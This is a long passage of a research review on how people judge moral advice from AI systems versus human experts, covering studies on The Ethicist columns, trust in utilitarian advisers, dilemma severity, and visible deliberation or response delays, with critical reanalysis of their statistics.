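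Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more thoughtful than Appiah's, but not significantly more nuanced. The thoughtfulness ratings support the view that people prefer AI advice because it is more deliberative. The nuance ratings are some evidence against that view, since nuance comes largely from taking opposing considerations seriously. Neither rating can show whether the view is correct, because the researchers did not vary how much deliberation the answers contained.

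The choice of questions may also be flawed. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) notes that the period covered by GPT-4o's training data overlaps with the dates of at least some of the columns. If the training data included Appiah's published reply to a question, GPT-4o could have borrowed from it.

### Scholars and clergy as judges

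Meincke and colleagues avoided that problem by using 20 questions that appeared in The Ethicist after GPT-4's release in March 2023. To make the writing styles more similar, they also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example before it answered.

The researchers ran a pilot study in the autumn of 2023 with three groups of judges: 100 people from the survey platform Prolific, 69 MBA students at the Wharton business school, and a panel of 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). One expert never responded. They wanted judges with relevant training because laypeople might miss subtle flaws in a moral argument. None of the judges knew which advice came from GPT-4.

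Some judges saw one piece of advice at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). The pilot can't show which was better, but it makes a large advantage for Appiah unlikely.

The remaining judges saw both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's advice in 57% of cases, which is barely distinguishable from an even split. The share was 59.6% among people from Prolific, 55.5% among the experts and 51.3% among the MBA students, and only the Prolific result was statistically significant.

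The figure for the experts is the most interesting and the least certain. It comes from only 11 people, because the other six who responded were rating single pieces of advice. The study reports its uncertainty as odds, which can be converted into shares:

$$\text{share choosing AI} = \frac{\text{odds}}{1 + \text{odds}}$$

The 95% confidence interval for the odds of experts choosing GPT-4 runs from 0.51 to 3.00, which corresponds to choosing it between 34% and 75% of the time. The researchers conclude that experts find the AI's advice as valuable as Appiah's, but a safer conclusion is that this small panel showed no clear preference.

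### Good advice and advice that reads well

Blind comparisons are a good test of perceived quality because they remove the influence of reputation. These studies are fairly strong evidence that ordinary American readers find a chatbot's written moral advice at least as good as a respected columnist's when they don't know who wrote it. The studies don't show whether the advice is correct, since there is no independent record of what Appiah's readers ought to have done.

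Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made a related objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He argued that someone reading quickly might have legitimate trouble accepting an answer Appiah had thought about at length, and that the average verdict of online workers isn't more reliable than Appiah's own. Suppose a mother asks whether she may read her teenage son's messages, and mentions in passing that she once promised him she wouldn't. A hurried reader could easily prefer a warm, well-organised reply that overlooks the promise to one built around it.

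Some of the judges were certainly hurried. In the pilot, Meincke and colleagues discarded every response that came within 20 seconds of the dilemma appearing, which removed about one in seven of the MBA students' responses. They discarded none of the experts', which is one reason to give the small panel more weight than its size suggests. However, the experts' approval is still only a judgment of quality, though a better-informed one. Marcus's argument shows only that a majority vote by casual readers is weak evidence about whether Appiah's advice was better or worse.

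Christian Terwiesch, one of the pilot's authors, told Scientific American that a persuasive system could also persuade people that its ethical advice is good. In their paper, he and his colleagues concede that participants judged the advice and its delivery together. Having GPT-4 imitate Appiah's style narrowed the difference in delivery, but GPT-4 may still have been smoother or more persuasive than he was.

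### Showing people who wrote the advice

The pilot did not show whether people would still choose the AI's advice if they knew its source. Meincke and colleagues tested this in a larger experiment after a journal had reviewed and accepted their plan. They randomly assigned people from Prolific to three groups, and 642 remained after exclusions. Each participant saw five of the same 20 dilemmas and imagined being the reader who had sent in the question.

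| Group | What participants saw | What they answered | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice (219 people) | The dilemma only | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT? | 27.4% |
| Sources shown (211 people) | The dilemma and both pieces of advice, correctly labelled | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 46.8% |
| Sources hidden (212 people) | The dilemma and both pieces of advice, unlabelled | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 53.7% |

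The researchers interpret the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% as the effect of seeing how good the AI's advice is, but they acknowledge that the question also changed. People who saw no advice chose an adviser, while people in the other two groups judged which text was more useful. The wording for those two groups also differed slightly from the plan, which shifted the emphasis from using advice to evaluating it. Some or all of the rise could therefore come from the wording.

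The same people can answer the two questions very differently. After comparing the unlabelled answers, Howe and colleagues' participants said whether they would want a human or a computer to answer a social dilemma of their own. The human was chosen by 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second, although most participants had just preferred the computer's answer. The remaining 23% and 15% chose the computer, which is lower than the 27.4% in Meincke's group that saw no advice. These shares might have been higher if reading good AI advice were enough to make people want an AI adviser.

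Howe's participants didn't know which answer was ChatGPT's, though, so they couldn't learn that the advice they liked came from a computer. Howe and colleagues suggest that telling them might have made them more willing to consult one. An experimenter could test this by showing people the labelled advice and then asking which adviser they would want next time. It would still be hard to compare their answers with those of people who had seen no advice, because those people had to imagine what "an AI such as ChatGPT" would write, whereas the actual advice came from a model that had been given an example of Appiah's prose.

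The comparison between shown and hidden sources has none of these problems. Both groups read the same texts and answered the same question, and only the labels differed. Labeling the sources lowered the AI's share of choices from 53.7% to 46.8%. The odds of choosing the AI were 1.38 times as high when the source was hidden (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.73). The effect was modest, moving the AI from slightly ahead of Appiah to slightly behind him.

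The study's abstract makes the result look more dramatic by counting everyone who chose the human's advice as showing algorithm aversion. On this count, "algorithm aversion" falls from 72.6% to 53.2% and then to 46.3%. But the last figure comes from people who did not know which advice the AI had written, so algorithm aversion can't explain their choice. They presumably chose Appiah's advice because they thought it was better. The evidence of aversion is the 6.9-point difference between the last two figures.

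Even that difference may not be entirely aversion. Participants also rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from 1 to 7, and the study's statistical model implies these averages:

| | Sources hidden | Sources shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appiah's advice | 4.94 | 5.18 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4's advice | 5.05 | 4.90 | −0.15 |

The labels seem to have helped Appiah at least as much as they hurt the AI, whose drop is not statistically significant on its own. People may have been rewarding an expert more than penalizing the AI. An experiment could separate these effects by attributing the human advice to an ordinary reader. The human adviser's expertise might matter, because people trusted the chatbot more in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, where the human advisers were ordinary participants.

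Evidence from related kinds of advice fits either explanation. In *Me vs. the machine*, participants rated ChatGPT's advice more highly than human advice only when they didn't know that ChatGPT had written it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, clinicians judged psychological advice from GPT-4 and from the experts of a Swedish newspaper column. They could not tell the two apart, but they rated advice higher for scientific quality and empathy when they believed an expert had written it. Like Garcia's raters, the clinicians formed these beliefs themselves, so they may have attributed advice to an expert because they already liked it.

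These results don't measure willingness to follow the advice. Participants in Meincke's experiment had not sent in the question and would not face the consequences of the answer, and "more useful to the reader" is a judgment about a text. The researchers list this among their limitations, along with a programming error that left out the planned attention checks. Careless responses from participants would tend to reduce the differences between groups, so the true effect of the labels could be somewhat larger than 6.9 points.

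### Four dilemmas that went the other way

In four of the 20 dilemmas, a smaller share of people chose the AI after reading the labelled advice than without seeing any, and the researchers judged that this was unlikely to be due to chance. When they reread the four, they found them less emotionally loaded than the other 16, which included cases of infidelity. One of the four was about moving other people's unattended gear on a beach, and another was about paying admission to a Confederate historical site.

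This could suggest that AI advice wins people over when a question is painful and loses them when it is trivial, which would fit a preference that grows with the stakes. Four cases are very thin support for that. The researchers looked for a common feature only after they knew which dilemmas had reversed, and almost any four questions have something in common. How surprising the pattern is depends on how many light questions there were to begin with. If 10 of the 20 were light, four drawn at random would all be light about 4% of the time:

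$$\frac{10}{20} \times \frac{9}{19} \times \frac{8}{18} \times \frac{7}{17} \approx 0.04$$

If 14 of them were light, the chance would be about 21%. The researchers did not sort the dilemmas in advance, so neither figure is a test.

The researchers also noticed that in these four cases Appiah gave clear instructions, while the AI's advice was more abstract. This difference may fully explain the drop. Someone asking whether to move a stranger's beach chair probably wants a yes or a no, and would choose the adviser who gave one. If so, the drop has nothing to do with emotion or stakes, and it suggests that readers sometimes prefer a plain verdict to a longer discussion.

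People may be happier to ask ChatGPT about beach chairs than about an affair, so support for the AI may have dropped on the lighter questions partly because it started higher there. As with the overall result, the comparison is also with the group that saw no advice, which was asked a differently worded question. The change in wording may have affected some dilemmas more than others.

Emotional load is a poor measure of a dilemma's stakes. A question about infidelity can be agonising without putting anyone in physical danger, and a dry question about a pension fund could affect thousands of people. The Ethicist rarely deals with life-and-death choices, so its dilemmas cover only a narrow range of stakes.

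The researchers also looked for unusual dilemmas in the comparison between shown and hidden sources, where the question stayed the same, but found none. Each group had only about 53 answers per dilemma, so they could have missed a moderate difference, but there was no sign that labels mattered more for the painful questions than for the one about beach chairs.

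## Distrust of advisers that would sacrifice one to save many

In the columnist experiments, people compared different advice, so they could prefer one piece for its content as well as its source. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, gave human and AI advisers the same words. In two experiments with about 2,000 people in the UK, participants still trusted the AI adviser less. They also tended to distrust advisers who would sacrifice one person to save several, but this depended on how the person would die.

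### The same words from a human and an AI

The first experiment had 1,008 participants after exclusions. Half read about human experts who draw on extensive training to make recommendations in hard moral cases, and the other half read about artificial moral advisers that draw on the latest advances in machine learning. Each participant then saw two dilemmas, each with a different adviser of the kind they had read about.

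In one type of dilemma, harming a person was the means of saving the others. Someone could smother a crying baby so that soldiers would not find the people hiding in a cellar, or crash into a motorcyclist to prevent a pile-up that would kill many more. In the other type, the death was a side effect, as in the switch version of the trolley problem. Someone could redirect poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients into a room with one, or divert oxygen on a damaged submarine away from an unconscious person. These two types correspond roughly to personal and impersonal dilemmas.

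Participants recorded their own view before reading the advice. The utilitarian advice was that ethics requires thinking about the greater good, and that killing one person would have better consequences overall. The non-utilitarian advice was that killing is simply wrong, even when it has good consequences. Participants then rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

The size of the gap between human and AI advisers can be estimated from the published F statistic, which compares the difference between groups with the variation within them:

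$$d \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{F}{N}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{41.75}{1008}} \approx 0.41$$

About 66% of the people who read about human advisers trusted them more than the average person who read about AI advisers trusted the AI. In the second experiment, with 1,030 people, the effect size was d ≈ 0.44. In both experiments, participants were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues and said they would blame someone more for following its advice.

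This distrust was relative, since AI advisers still tended to score above the midpoint of the scale. The human advisers were also experts, unlike those in the donation experiment, where people trusted the chatbot more. Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean less influence. Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that advice shifted people's verdicts on the footbridge case equally whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human.

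### Does agreeing with the advice remove the distrust?

The second experiment reused the baby and motorcyclist cases and added two dilemmas in which nobody has to be harmed. In one, an engineer can spend a week rebuilding houses for strangers or keep her lonely mother company after an operation. In the other, a father can give his savings to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. The utilitarian advice was to rebuild the houses and to give to the malaria charity.

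| Type of dilemma | Participants who favoured the utilitarian option | Which adviser they trusted more | After adjusting for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death as a side effect, first experiment | 70% | Utilitarian | Non-utilitarian, slightly |
| Harm as the means, first experiment | 42% | Non-utilitarian | Non-utilitarian, slightly |
| Harm as the means, second experiment | 45% | Non-utilitarian | Non-utilitarian, slightly |
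| Strangers or someone close, second experiment | 22% | Non-utilitarian | No significant difference |

The third column largely follows the second. People trusted utilitarian advisers when most participants favoured the utilitarian option, and distrusted them otherwise. To separate distrust from disagreement, Myers and Everett scored how well the advice matched each participant's own view. They then adjusted for this score, in effect comparing people who agreed with the advice equally. Agreement was by far the strongest predictor of trust. After the adjustment, the distrust of advisers who put strangers first disappeared, but some distrust remained of advisers who would sacrifice someone.

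The penalty that remained after the adjustment is small, and its statistics are unclear. In one row of results from the second experiment, the effect of the advice has an F of 74.49 and a p-value of 0.861. With about a thousand participants, an F that large would give a p-value far below 0.001, so the two numbers can't come from the same test. The F statistics probably describe the effect before the adjustment. If so, the regression coefficients are a better guide, and they suggest a penalty of about a tenth of a standard deviation for AI advisers. In the second experiment, the penalty for endorsing the sacrifice was significantly larger for human advisers than for AI advisers.

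Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones even when they agreed equally with both. They also seem to have thought that good advice from an AI was more likely to be a fluke. The more they agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that adviser about a different problem, but agreeing with an AI did not raise their expectations in the same way.

People trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and in some dilemmas they distrusted advisers who gave utilitarian advice. But the gap between human and AI advisers was not significantly wider for utilitarian advice in either experiment, and endorsing a sacrifice reduced trust in humans more than in AI. The University of Kent's summary of the research, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, reports that people trust AI advisers less than humans "particularly" when the AI's advice is utilitarian, which the data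 don't show.

### What people expect an AI to recommend

Participants expected AI to be utilitarian. In the second experiment, non-utilitarian advice surprised them more when it came from an AI than from a human, and the reverse was true for utilitarian advice.

A later study tested the same expectation without labels. It asked 377 people about an office where an armed man has planted a bomb. He will call off the explosion if James, an employee, kills a colleague at random, which would save the other five. One variation replaced James with Julie, and another raised the number of people saved to about 1,000. Participants saw how four unnamed advisers answered all three versions:

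| Adviser's pattern | James, to save 5 | Julie, to save 5 | James, to save 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sacrifices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never sacrifices | No | No | No |
| Responds to the numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Responds to an irrelevant detail | No | Yes | No |

When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% of participants picked the one that always sacrifices one person to save many, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. The adviser that never does this was the most common choice for the human, at 38.2%. If people simply thought of AI as erratic, they would have picked the adviser that changed its answer for Julie. They did pick the erratic adviser in an earlier version of the study, which had 189 participants and no adviser that always sacrificed one person.

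Participants most trusted the adviser that never sacrifices one person to save many. They trusted it more than the adviser that responds to the numbers, although they agreed with both about equally often. Myers and Everett had predicted the opposite because they assumed people would value an adviser who notices when a morally relevant fact has changed.

### Where the aversion might come from

Bigman and Gray offered an explanation seven years earlier in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. They argued that people think moral decisions require a mind with both agency (the capacity to think and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel), and that machines seem to have some agency but almost no experience.

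Most of their nine studies concern delegation. American and Canadian participants rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for a machine or a human to make a life-and-death decision. For decisions on the road, a computer program averaged 2.80 and a human driver 4.33 (d = 1.60). The gap was about as large for parole decisions. It remained even when the outcome was good. In a drone strike scenario, the gap between a computer and an officer did not differ significantly between successful and failed strikes. In a medical story where a risky operation saved an injured child from paralysis, participants still rated the decision to operate as less permissible for a computer than for a doctor (2.71 against 3.43, d = 0.62).

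Participants who saw less mind in the decision-maker also found its decisions less permissible, and in most of the studies this statistically accounted for much or all of the gap. Bigman and Gray tried to make a medical computer seem to have more of a mind by giving it an expressive voice and having it describe its feelings. Ratings of its capacity for experience rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but ratings of permissibility barely moved (2.29 to 2.43, not significant). The test was weak, because most people evidently still didn't believe the computer felt anything. They may also have found the emotional voice unsettling.

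People were much more comfortable with a machine that only advised. When 100 participants were asked who should decide on the child's operation, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 64 the doctor with a recommendation from the computer. People were also more likely to choose the computer when they could see that it had a better record than the doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, only 7% chose the computer; when the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did. But when other participants judged just one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference.

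Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, proposed that people object to algorithms because they think algorithms decide by picking a measurable outcome and maximising it. A lack of feeling doesn't explain why people expect AI to be utilitarian. In one of their studies, about 700 Americans considered a health insurer's decisions, ranging from who should receive advertisements to which prescriptions to cover. They rated an algorithm as more likely than an employee to maximise in every decision, by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. In another study, participants were more likely to say they would leave the insurer over its use of an algorithm when they thought the decision was a moral one.

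The researchers tested whether maximising was the problem by telling some participants that the insurer would train its decision-maker, human or algorithm, to weigh only measurable costs and benefits when choosing which prescriptions to cover. The table shows how likely participants were to leave the insurer, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Decision-maker | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise | Change |
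|---|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 | +0.56 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 | +0.17 |

People objected much more to a human adviser who had been trained to maximise, while the same training added little to their objections to an algorithm, presumably because they already expected algorithms to maximise. The gap between the two fell from 0.81 to 0.42, so beliefs about maximising might account for roughly half of it. Even this may exaggerate how much people dislike utilitarian reasoning, because participants could easily have assumed that an insurance company would maximise its profits, a good reason to leave that has little to do with the greater good.

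Dietvorst and Bartels also provide some of the more direct evidence on whether resistance grows with the stakes. About 400 people considered who should receive scarce goods, from shop coupons to a place on a rescue helicopter. They were told that a human and an algorithm would perform equally well, and they rated how serious a mistake would be, how important the decision was and how high the stakes were. Within each type of decision, people who saw it as a moral matter preferred a human more strongly, but these three ratings made no detectable difference. People may therefore resist algorithms in flood rescues because they see rescue as a moral question rather than because the stakes are high.

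### A robot in a coal mine

A smaller experiment seems to contradict the distrust of utilitarian advisers. Participants in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) read about a train with failed brakes that is about to kill four miners. A repairman can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one, and asks his assistant what to do. The assistant was either a person or an advanced robot, and advised him either to switch the train or to leave it alone.

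On a scale from 0 to 7, trust averaged 4.66 for advisers who recommended switching the train and 3.92 for those who recommended inaction (d ≈ 0.57). People trusted robots less than humans when the advice was inaction (3.58 against 4.25). There was no sign of this gap when the advice was to switch, and in that case people rated the robot as more capable and reliable than the human.

The two studies mostly agree when their scenarios are matched. In the miner scenario, the single miner dies as a side effect of saving the others, and Myers and Everett also found that people trusted utilitarian advisers more in such cases. Neither experiment suggests that utilitarian advice reduces trust in an AI more than in a human. After adjusting for agreement, however, Myers and Everett report a slight preference for non-utilitarian advisers even in side-effect cases. Starr and colleagues did not make that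 adjustment.

The two studies' different measures of trust explain less of the difference in their results. Starr and colleagues combined 16 ratings, half of them about capability and reliability, whereas Myers and Everett asked one question about trustworthiness. An assistant who recommends action might seem more competent, which would raise the combined score. But ratings of ethics and sincerity alone were also higher for advice to switch (4.41 versus 3.80).

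The exclusions are a bigger concern. The researchers removed 39% of the people who read about a robot for rejecting the idea of blaming one, along with others who didn't think giving advice deserved blame. The 71 to 77 people left in each group may have been unusually willing to treat a robot as a moral agent, so the comparison between robots and humans is less reliable than the comparison between the two kinds of advice.

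It also matters whether the robot makes the decision or only advises on it. Starr and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a robot or a human made the decision. People blamed a human more than a robot for sacrificing one person to save several, and blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to. Both still received more blame for acting than for doing nothing. These results suggest that people tolerate utilitarian decisions more from robots than from humans, but they don't show that people would trust a robot that recommends such decisions.

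People may also expect robots to act, more than they expect them to save the most people. In most sacrificial dilemmas, the utilitarian option is to act and the alternative is to do nothing. Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, removed the option of doing nothing by having a rescuer save either two people who had caused an accident or the one innocent victim. Across several experiments and a survey of about 19,000 people, participants judged a robot more favourably for saving the innocent person. Guilt and innocence complicate the comparison, but if people generally wanted robots to be utilitarian, we would expect them to favour saving the two.

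### Do the models fit the expectation?

The expectation that AI is utilitarian has held for only some models. In the moral Turing test, text-davinci-003 was less willing than people to endorse the harm in personal dilemmas. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) found that two OpenAI models released months apart in 2024 differed sharply. They put the trolley and footbridge problems to each model 1,000 times, asking for a yes or no and the number of people who would die.

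| | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever: yes | 41.5% | 99.2% |
| Push the man: yes | 0% | 40.1% |
| Push the man: no | 89.0% | 19.4% |
| Push the man: refused to answer | 1.8% | 33.1% |

In the footbridge case, where most people reject pushing someone off the bridge, GPT-4o never endorsed the push, while o1-mini endorsed it in most cases when it didn't refuse to answer. OpenAI designed o1-mini to work through problems step by step before answering, so the result might suggest that deliberation makes a model more utilitarian, but the two models also differ in other ways, and Pfeffer and colleagues used only one wording of each famous problem. Asking for a death toll may also have drawn attention to the numbers. Both models received the same wording, so it can't easily explain the difference between them, but it makes comparisons with human answers less reliable.

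Results are less consistent across a wider set of cases. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) presented 12 scenarios to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet that Iranian participants had answered in earlier studies. The scenarios ranged from taking a patient off a ventilator to lying on a CV. Both models gave utilitarian answers to some and non-utilitarian answers to others, depending on the details.

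AI companies have since replaced all these models, and such a tendency can change quickly, as it did between GPT-4o and o1-mini. Someone who learned what to expect from ChatGPT's advice in the summer of 2024 could have been wrong by autumn without noticing that the model had changed.

### Deliberation or cold calculation

Distrust of utilitarian advisers complicates the idea that people prefer AI advice because it is deliberative. The most recognisable way to deliberate about a sacrificial dilemma is to compare what happens to the people on each side, and people may read that comparison as cold calculation. If they do, an AI could lose trust by showing its reasoning. In the moral Turing test, words such as "lives" and "save" predicted disagreement with an answer, which is consistent with this worry but does not establish it.

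Myers and Everett always changed the verdict and the justification together. The adviser who endorsed the sacrifice talked about consequences, while the one who refused talked about a duty not to kill. The results therefore can't show whether participants disliked the verdict, the language of consequences, or both. Both justifications also contained little deliberation, since each applied a single principle in one sentence.

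Their bomb study bears more directly on deliberation, because one adviser changed its answer when the number of people at risk rose from five to a thousand. An adviser that weighs considerations should sometimes do this, but participants trusted the one that did less than one that never changed its answer. They saw only its verdicts, however, and without an explanation the change could look like indecision or a lack of principle. The adviser might have seemed thoughtful if it had explained that a thousand other lives were at risk.

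Myers and Everett also cite a 2016 study by Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett, in which people distrusted a utilitarian less if that person had found the judgment very difficult. Admitting difficulty shows that the person takes the sacrificed life seriously. Similarly, the insurer's customers in Dietvorst and Bartels objected to a process that would weigh only measurable costs and benefits. An adviser that also weighed promises, consent and the wrong of killing would deliberate more and might seem less cold.

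An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the adviser's verdict and reasoning independently. One adviser would count the lives and endorse the sacrifice, and another would count them and refuse because the numbers don't justify the killing. Two more would reach the same verdicts without counting anything. If people distrusted both advisers who counted, the cause would be the language of calculation, and if they distrusted both who endorsed the sacrifice, the cause would be the verdict.

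Utilitarian advice may not always put people off. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people attributed more moral agency to a competent-sounding chatbot than to a warm one in severe cases, particularly when the competent one gave utilitarian advice.

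## How severity and visible deliberation change trust

Few researchers have varied how much harm a moral choice would do and then asked people about an AI adviser. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, did so with 447 people in China, most of them young, urban and university-educated. Their experiment is fairly direct evidence that severity affects how people see an AI adviser, but weaker evidence about trust or deliberation.

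### A warm chatbot and a formal one

Participants first talked to a chatbot about personal stress for about six minutes. Some got a sympathetic chatbot that used emojis, and others got a formal one that kept to the task. Each participant then read a moral dilemma, either a mild one in which people could be harmed but not killed, or a severe one in which lives were at risk. The chatbot, using an answer the researchers had written beforehand, either accepted harm to one person to save more people or refused to cause harm on principle.

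Participants then rated the chatbot's trustworthiness, its moral agency (whether it makes deliberate choices and is accountable for them), and its moral emotion (whether it feels or expresses concern for others).

According to PsyPost, the chatbot's manner made little difference by itself. In mild cases, participants credited the warm chatbot with more moral emotion and generally found it more trustworthy. In severe cases, they credited the formal chatbot with more moral agency and moral emotion, particularly when it recommended the sacrifice. They also saw slightly more moral emotion in a chatbot that accepted the sacrifice than in one that refused, which seems to conflict with the idea that utilitarian advice sounds cold. Zhang suggests that participants saw accepting the sacrifice as concern for saving as many lives as possible.

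PsyPost reports higher trust only for the warm chatbot in mild cases. In severe cases, people attributed more moral agency to the formal chatbot, but someone can have moral agency without deserving trust. A burglar, for example, chooses to break in and is to blame for it, but isn't trustworthy.

Other research also suggests keeping these judgments separate. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, asked 758 people to imagine consulting a chatbot about moral dilemmas. People who saw it as more autonomous and intentional also saw it as better able to tell right from wrong. But those who thought it more intelligent rated its morality higher, but not its agency. The survey measured everything at once, so it can't show whether one impression causes another. Banks, in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic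 in Zero-History HRI*, found that people's first judgments of a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness tend to be related, but describes the link as unstable.

The formal chatbot wasn't necessarily more deliberative either. According to PsyPost, participants learned the chatbot's manner from the conversation about stress, where the formal version put efficiency and logic first, and an efficient adviser might well deliberate less. The answers to the dilemmas differed in the principle they applied, but PsyPost doesn't mention any difference in how thoroughly they argued for it. Zhang's comment that people may expect "a more careful and reasoned response" in severe cases is plausible, but the experiment doesn't seem to have varied how careful the reasoning was.

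A formal manner could also increase trust by making a chatbot seem intelligent. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants on whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. Describing an AI as more intelligent led people to expect it to be more moral, even though the description included no moral reasoning.

PsyPost gives no effect sizes, but the size of the sample limits how precise the results can be. The claim that a formal manner helps in severe cases, and especially with utilitarian advice, depends on comparing all eight combinations of manner, severity and verdict, with about 56 people in each. If *N* people are evenly divided among the groups and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors are:

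$$\text{effect of manner} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad \text{manner} \times \text{severity} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad \text{manner} \times \text{severity} \times \text{verdict} = \frac{8}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For 447 people, these standard errors are about 0.09, 0.19 and 0.38. An estimate has to be roughly twice its standard error to be statistically significant, so the full three-way pattern would need to be about 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for a study of tone.

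All the participants rated a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether severity changes people's preference between AI and human advisers. Dietvorst and Bartels compared humans with algorithms and detected no effect of perceived stakes on that preference.

### When hesitation looks like temptation

People who see an adviser deliberate also learn something about the adviser. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) asked 119 people to judge two men who had each found a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decided quickly what to do, while Nate decided "only after long and careful deliberation". Some participants read that both men handed in the wallet, and others read that both kept the money.

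Nate's deliberation led participants to judge his character more favorably than Justin's when both men kept the money, but less favorably when both returned it. Participants thought Justin was far more certain of his decision (6.17 against 2.33 on a seven-point scale), and this perceived certainty statistically accounted for the difference in their character judgments.

The second experiment had higher stakes. In a story given to 553 students, a wealthy employer offers to triple the salary of Pamela, a struggling mother, if she lets him adopt her son. She suspects that his interest in the boy is unsavoury. Pamela takes either three seconds or three days to accept or refuse. The table shows how much more, in participants' view, she was motivated by protecting her children than by getting money.

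| | Decides in three seconds | Decides in three days |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 3.89 | 2.78 |
| Accepts | −3.32 | −1.68 |

Pamela's three-day delay moved both scores towards zero, because participants inferred that she had felt conflicting motives. They judged her character more harshly if she accepted at once than if she took three days (d ≈ 0.5). They judged her slightly more favourably if she refused at once than if she took three days, but that difference was not statistically significant (d ≈ 0.2).

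Jillian Jordan and colleagues found something similar in economic games in 2016. People placed more trust in partners who agreed to help without first checking how much it would cost them. A friend who asks exactly what a favor involves before agreeing may still help, but has also shown that they would refuse if it involved too much.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Everett, Pizarro and Crockett that people distrust a utilitarian less if the judgment was difficult. The results probably differ because of what the person is hesitating over. Pamela is weighing her son's safety against money, so any hesitation suggests she is tempted. Someone deciding whether to sacrifice one person for five will wrong or fail somebody either way, so hesitation suggests they take both sides seriously. A 2014 study by Kupor and colleagues, cited in *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026),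 fits this explanation. It found that observers preferred decision-makers whose amount of thought matched the difficulty of the task.

If this is right, higher stakes do not always make visible deliberation more welcome. Pamela's decision is about as serious as a decision can be, yet the best thing she can do is refuse immediately. The same is true of some dilemmas in Garcia's experiment. An adviser who carefully weighed an injured man's leg against a car's leather seats would seem monstrous.

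Critcher's participants judged people who could gain by doing wrong, for example by keeping the money in a wallet. A chatbot has no use for money, so its hesitation may be less likely to look like temptation. It could still look like moral confusion, for instance if the chatbot answered a question about an abused child with a balanced list of pros and cons.

People also become more confident in their own decisions after deliberating. *Trust in deliberation* (Scherer, de Vries and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments in which people made hypothetical medical decisions either intuitively or by deliberating. Those who deliberated felt better about their decisions, even when they would have made the same choice intuitively and even when the choice was bad. In the second experiment, this confidence stemmed from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes,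 rather than from a wish to justify the effort.

Deliberation doesn't necessarily change the decision even when the illness is real. In a randomised trial, *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, seriously ill hospital patients encouraged to deliberate expressed much the same preferences about life-sustaining treatment as patients who had to answer intuitively. Neither study involved an adviser, but they suggest that someone who works through a chatbot's list of considerations could be more satisfied with a decision that is no better, and might credit the chatbot for it.

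### Slow answers from a machine

In research by Efendić and colleagues in 2020, which Chen and colleagues summarise, people thought an algorithm's slow predictions were less accurate and relied on them less. They took the delay as a sign of effort, as they might with a person, but saw no reason to value that effort because they assumed that making predictions is easy for an algorithm.

People might respond differently to a slow answer when the question is a moral one, which they may expect a machine to find hard. Most research on response delays has used more ordinary questions. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 Americans use GPT-4o for writing or for advice, such as how to reply to a friend who wants to become a full-time artist. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting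 each answer.

| Wait before the answer began | Thoughtfulness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 |

Participants found the two-second answers significantly less thoughtful than the slower ones, but trust did not differ significantly. A wait can make a chatbot seem more deliberative without making people trust it more. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 described it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. About one in seven instead wondered whether something was wrong with the system, most often after the longest waits and in the advice tasks. Delays may bother people more in live conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that most participants would use the fastest system and rejected the slowest.

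A much larger study suggests that watching an answer being written matters more than waiting for it. Chen and colleagues used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models. When a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly either displayed a new answer as it was written or showed an old one all at once. Many old answers had first appeared word by word, so the researchers could compare identical texts shown both ways.

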